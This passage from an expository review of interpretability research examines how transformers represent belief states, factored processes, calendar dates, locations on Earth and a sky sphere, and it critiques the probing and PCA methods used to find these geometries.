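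The regression had only 65 unknowns for each target dimension, and there are 59,049 sequences of ten letters alone, so it couldn't have forced this match. A projection fitted to 20% of the data had a similar error on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the projection put every point near the centre of the triangle, which is the best fit when activations and beliefs are unrelated. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture and the random starting weights don't account for it.

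The fractal could also come from the model's next-letter predictions alone, and this explanation is harder to exclude. In the version of Mess3 above, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the probability of state 1, and each of the other letters is related to its own state in the same way. A plot of the correct next-letter probabilities would therefore show the same fractal at 22% of the size. Any model that predicts well has to compute these probabilities, whether or not it keeps track of hidden states.

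Shai and colleagues addressed this with another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The regression failed on each layer alone but succeeded on the activations from all layers joined into one vector. Distances between the projected beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-bit forecasts ($R^2$ = 0.31).

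This result shows that the model distinguishes histories with the same immediate forecast. It is weaker evidence about how the activations arrange those histories. If the activations form 36 clusters, one for each belief, a regression with more than 35 coordinates can usually place the cluster centres anywhere, and even one layer of the Mess3 model had 64 coordinates. Shuffling the beliefs across individual sequences would hide this problem, because sequences in the same cluster would get different targets. A better control would shuffle the 36 target positions among whole clusters and refit the regression. If the shuffled arrangement fitted just as well, the geometry would have come from the regression.

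A transformer can also predict well without a linear map of beliefs, and Shai and colleagues cite an example with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether their own models carry out Bayesian updates.

### How attention changes the picture

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for the fractal with PCA, which doesn't use the beliefs. They trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and recorded the activations for all sequences of up to ten letters. The final activations showed the belief fractal, although in some cases they slightly rotated the PCA axes. The activations between attention and the MLP showed a different fractal.

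Bayes' rule works step by step, because each new belief depends on the previous one. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all positions at once. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore worked out what beliefs would look like if each letter made its own separate correction:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any letters, and $P(S_d \mid z_s)$ is the belief about the state at position $d$ given only the letter at position $s$. If the process moves to each other state with probability $x$, a letter's correction shrinks by a factor of $1-3x$ at every step, or 0.55 in the version above. The sum differs from the correct belief because it counts repeated evidence too heavily:

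| Letters seen | Probability of state 1, Bayes' rule | Probability of state 1, separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| A long run of As | 0.82 | 0.93 |

When each state emitted its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, the fractal this formula predicts closely matched the one after attention. Attention weights also fell with distance at about the predicted rate, whatever the letters were. The MLP then transforms the intermediate fractal into the correct one, although the researchers haven't fully explained how.

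The theory also predicts how many attention heads a model needs. If $x$ is above 1/3, the factor $1-3x$ is negative. At $x = 0.5$, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so an A one step ago is evidence against state 1 now, while an A two steps ago is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce the alternating signs. In this range, one-head models predicted worse and showed an incomplete fractal, while two-head models showed the full one. The difference in predictive accuracy supports the theory more strongly than a matching picture does, because accuracy doesn't depend on any projection.

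The shares of variance need more careful reading. In the table, $\alpha$ is the probability that a state emits its own letter.

| $x$ | $\alpha$ | Three components, after attention | Three components, final | First component alone, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 98.6% | 98.1% | 49.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 91.7% | 96.9% | 65.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 89.1% | 88.6% | 46.0% |

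The first three components hold over 90% of the variance in six of the eight cases, but the beliefs vary in only two dimensions. Mess3 is symmetric in its three states, so the beliefs vary equally in every direction across the triangle and should produce two components of equal size. In the first row, however, the first component of the final activations holds 96.2% of the variance and the second holds 2.1%. The first must mostly reflect something else, perhaps the position in the sequence. This row has the highest three-component total in the table, even though the belief triangle accounts for very little of the variance.

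### Several processes at once

Text has many hidden causes at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) imitated this by running five independent processes in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3. Each combination of the five outputs became one of 432 tokens, so nothing in a token showed that it had parts.

Each process has a belief that varies in two dimensions. A model could track all five beliefs separately in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, which the researchers call a factored representation. It could also track a joint belief over all combinations, which takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. Regression recovered the geometry of all five processes from the activations, but this doesn't show which representation the model uses, because the separate beliefs are linear functions of the joint one and regression would recover them in either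 case.

PCA can distinguish a joint representation from a factored one because it shows how many dimensions the activations occupy. The activations needed about 100 components to reach 95% of the variance before training and 11 after. The main model's 120 coordinates were too few for the joint representation, so it is more informative that a model with 480 coordinates also stayed close to the factored prediction.

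At step 0, PCA plots of the token embeddings had no visible order. After 500,000 steps, successive pairs of components, from the first two to the eleventh and twelfth, grouped the tokens by the outputs of different processes. About 12 directions held nearly all the structure, as expected, because three equally spaced outputs span two dimensions and four span three, which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. A standard plot of the first two components would show only part of this arrangement, and the colours would look mixed if a reader coloured the tokens by the wrong process.

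Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens at random, which correlates the beliefs about the five processes, so the ten-dimensional representation loses information. Models still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With heavier noise, the activations later spread into more dimensions. The researchers interpret the early compression as a built-in bias towards factoring. The number of dimensions fits that interpretation but doesn't by itself establish that these early dimensions are the factored ones.

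### Comparing shapes

The belief studies had one exact shape to test. For most concepts, several are plausible. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned the choice into a competition. For each candidate shape, their method does the following:

1. Define the distance $d_{ij}$ that the shape implies between every two labels. On a circle of dates, 31 December and 1 January are close together. On a line, they are as far apart as possible.
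2. Use classical multidimensional scaling to find coordinates with these distances.
3. Fit a regression from the activations to the coordinates, with a small penalty on large weights.
4. On held-out points, compare the projected distances $\hat d_{ij}$ with the ideal ones:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(\hat d_{ij} - d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}.$$

$S$ is called stress, and a lower value means a better fit. The researchers report $-\log S$, so higher is better. They gave language models short stories about three people and asked questions such as who did something first. A circle usually fitted calendar dates best, and a logarithmic line fitted durations best. When they asked who did something in spring, the same dates formed clusters by season.

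The scores were often close. For dates in Llama 3.2 3B, the circle scored 2.27, a semicircle 2.15, a line 1.85 and separate clusters 0.46. The researchers resampled the data 500 times and found that the circle's lead, though small, was statistically significant.

Testing on held-out points can't determine the shape either. Suppose 20 directions in activation space each respond to dates within a few weeks of a different point in the year. A weighted sum of these responses can approximate almost any smooth function of the date. Weights that follow a sine and a cosine give a circle, and weights that rise through the year give a line. Both projections would work on new dates, because both interpolate between the dates used to fit them. A good held-out score shows that a linear map can recover the date from the activations, which is compatible with several shapes.

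Locations on Earth are a real example. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of landmarks from Llama 2, which gave a flat map. The LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM* builds on their study by fitting a globe to activations from Llama 3 8B instead. The average error on held-out landmarks was 535 miles, measured straight through the Earth. A commenter suspected that much simpler models would give similar results, just because the names of nearby places occur together in text.

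Tiblias and colleagues compared such shapes for cities, and the sphere fitted best in all three models they tested. In Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 2.285, against 2.118 for the runner-up. The comparison can't distinguish shapes when there are only two labels, because there is only one distance to match. When months were labelled only as warm or cold, six of the seven shapes had identical scores. The circle failed only because its formula puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point.

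Shuffled labels ruled out simple overfitting. On durations and starting dates together, fits to the real labels scored between 2.17 and 2.60 in the three models, and fits to random labels scored about 0.5. The researchers also added noise to the fitted directions at the date's token in the first layer. Accuracy fell even when they disturbed only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The fitted directions carry information the model needs. But the noise destroys the date itself as well as its circular arrangement, so the test doesn't show that the model depends on that arrangement.

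### Stars on a sphere

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the night sky in seven open models, including Mistral Large 2. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each object into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", which gave 4,700 prompts, none containing coordinates.

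In every layer, they ran PCA on the activations at the last token and regressed the top four or eight components onto the objects' true positions on a unit sphere. To score the fit, they left out one object at a time, with all its prompts, and predicted its position using a regression fitted to the others. In six of the seven models, the predictions were clearly better than chance. The best layers reached an $R^2$ of 65% to 85% and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. Their picture of the sphere shows 38 selected objects at layer 66 of Mistral Large 2.

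Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since a regression on eight components fits only nine parameters for each target dimension. In many models, the sphere lay mainly on components 2 to 4, while the first component separated stars from constellations. The regression mostly had to rotate and rescale a sphere that was already present in the PCA components.

Leaving out one object is a lenient test. When Betelgeuse is missing, the fit still includes Orion, Rigel and the Orion Nebula. A model that only connects Betelgeuse with Orion would place it within about the radius of a constellation, typically 10 to 15 degrees, which is also the size of the best median errors. Leaving out every object within 30 degrees of the target would be stricter. The researchers also chose prompts about close neighbours partly because these gave better results. With general prompts such as "X was named after",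 the top eight components contained almost no trace of the sphere.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared the sphere with other shapes. A flat star chart has a seam where the sky's equivalent of longitude jumps from 360 degrees to 0, so objects on opposite sides of it are far apart on the chart but close together in the sky. They modelled the squared distances between objects, within the top eight components, as a sum of contributions from each coordinate of the sphere and the chart. The contribution from the chart's longitude was zero or negative. This is better evidence for the sphere than a good fit to it, because these distances don't come from a projection fitted to the sphere. They also found no consistent relationship between an object's distance from the centre of the sphere and its real distance from Earth, which counts against a three-dimensional map of space.

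Berdnikov and Liokumovich say the sphere is, as far as they know, the first curved feature of more than one dimension that doesn't split into simpler parts. The earlier fits to cities didn't test whether the sphere could be split.

The sphere may arise in the same way as the weekday circle. If objects are spread evenly over the sky, and the similarity of two activations depends only on the angle between their objects and falls as that angle grows, then the strongest patterns after centring are the sphere's three coordinates. Prompts about neighbouring objects call for the same answers, which encourages this kind of similarity. The researchers leave open whether co-occurrence in text explains the sphere.

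They also leave open what the models use the sphere for. When they asked the models for coordinates directly and let them reason first, the models located most of the stars and other non-constellation objects to within one degree, far more accurately than the sphere does. Only one of the seven models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had hardly any detectable sphere, but it still located over 70% of these objects to within one degree.

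The study reports no controls with shuffled labels or untrained models, and no interventions, so there is no evidence yet that the sphere affects the model's answers. One test would be to move a star's activation across the fitted sphere, keep its other components unchanged, and check whether the model names constellations near the new position. Moving it to a point between the known objects would be more informative than moving it to another star's exact position, because an exact match might make the model treat it as that other star.
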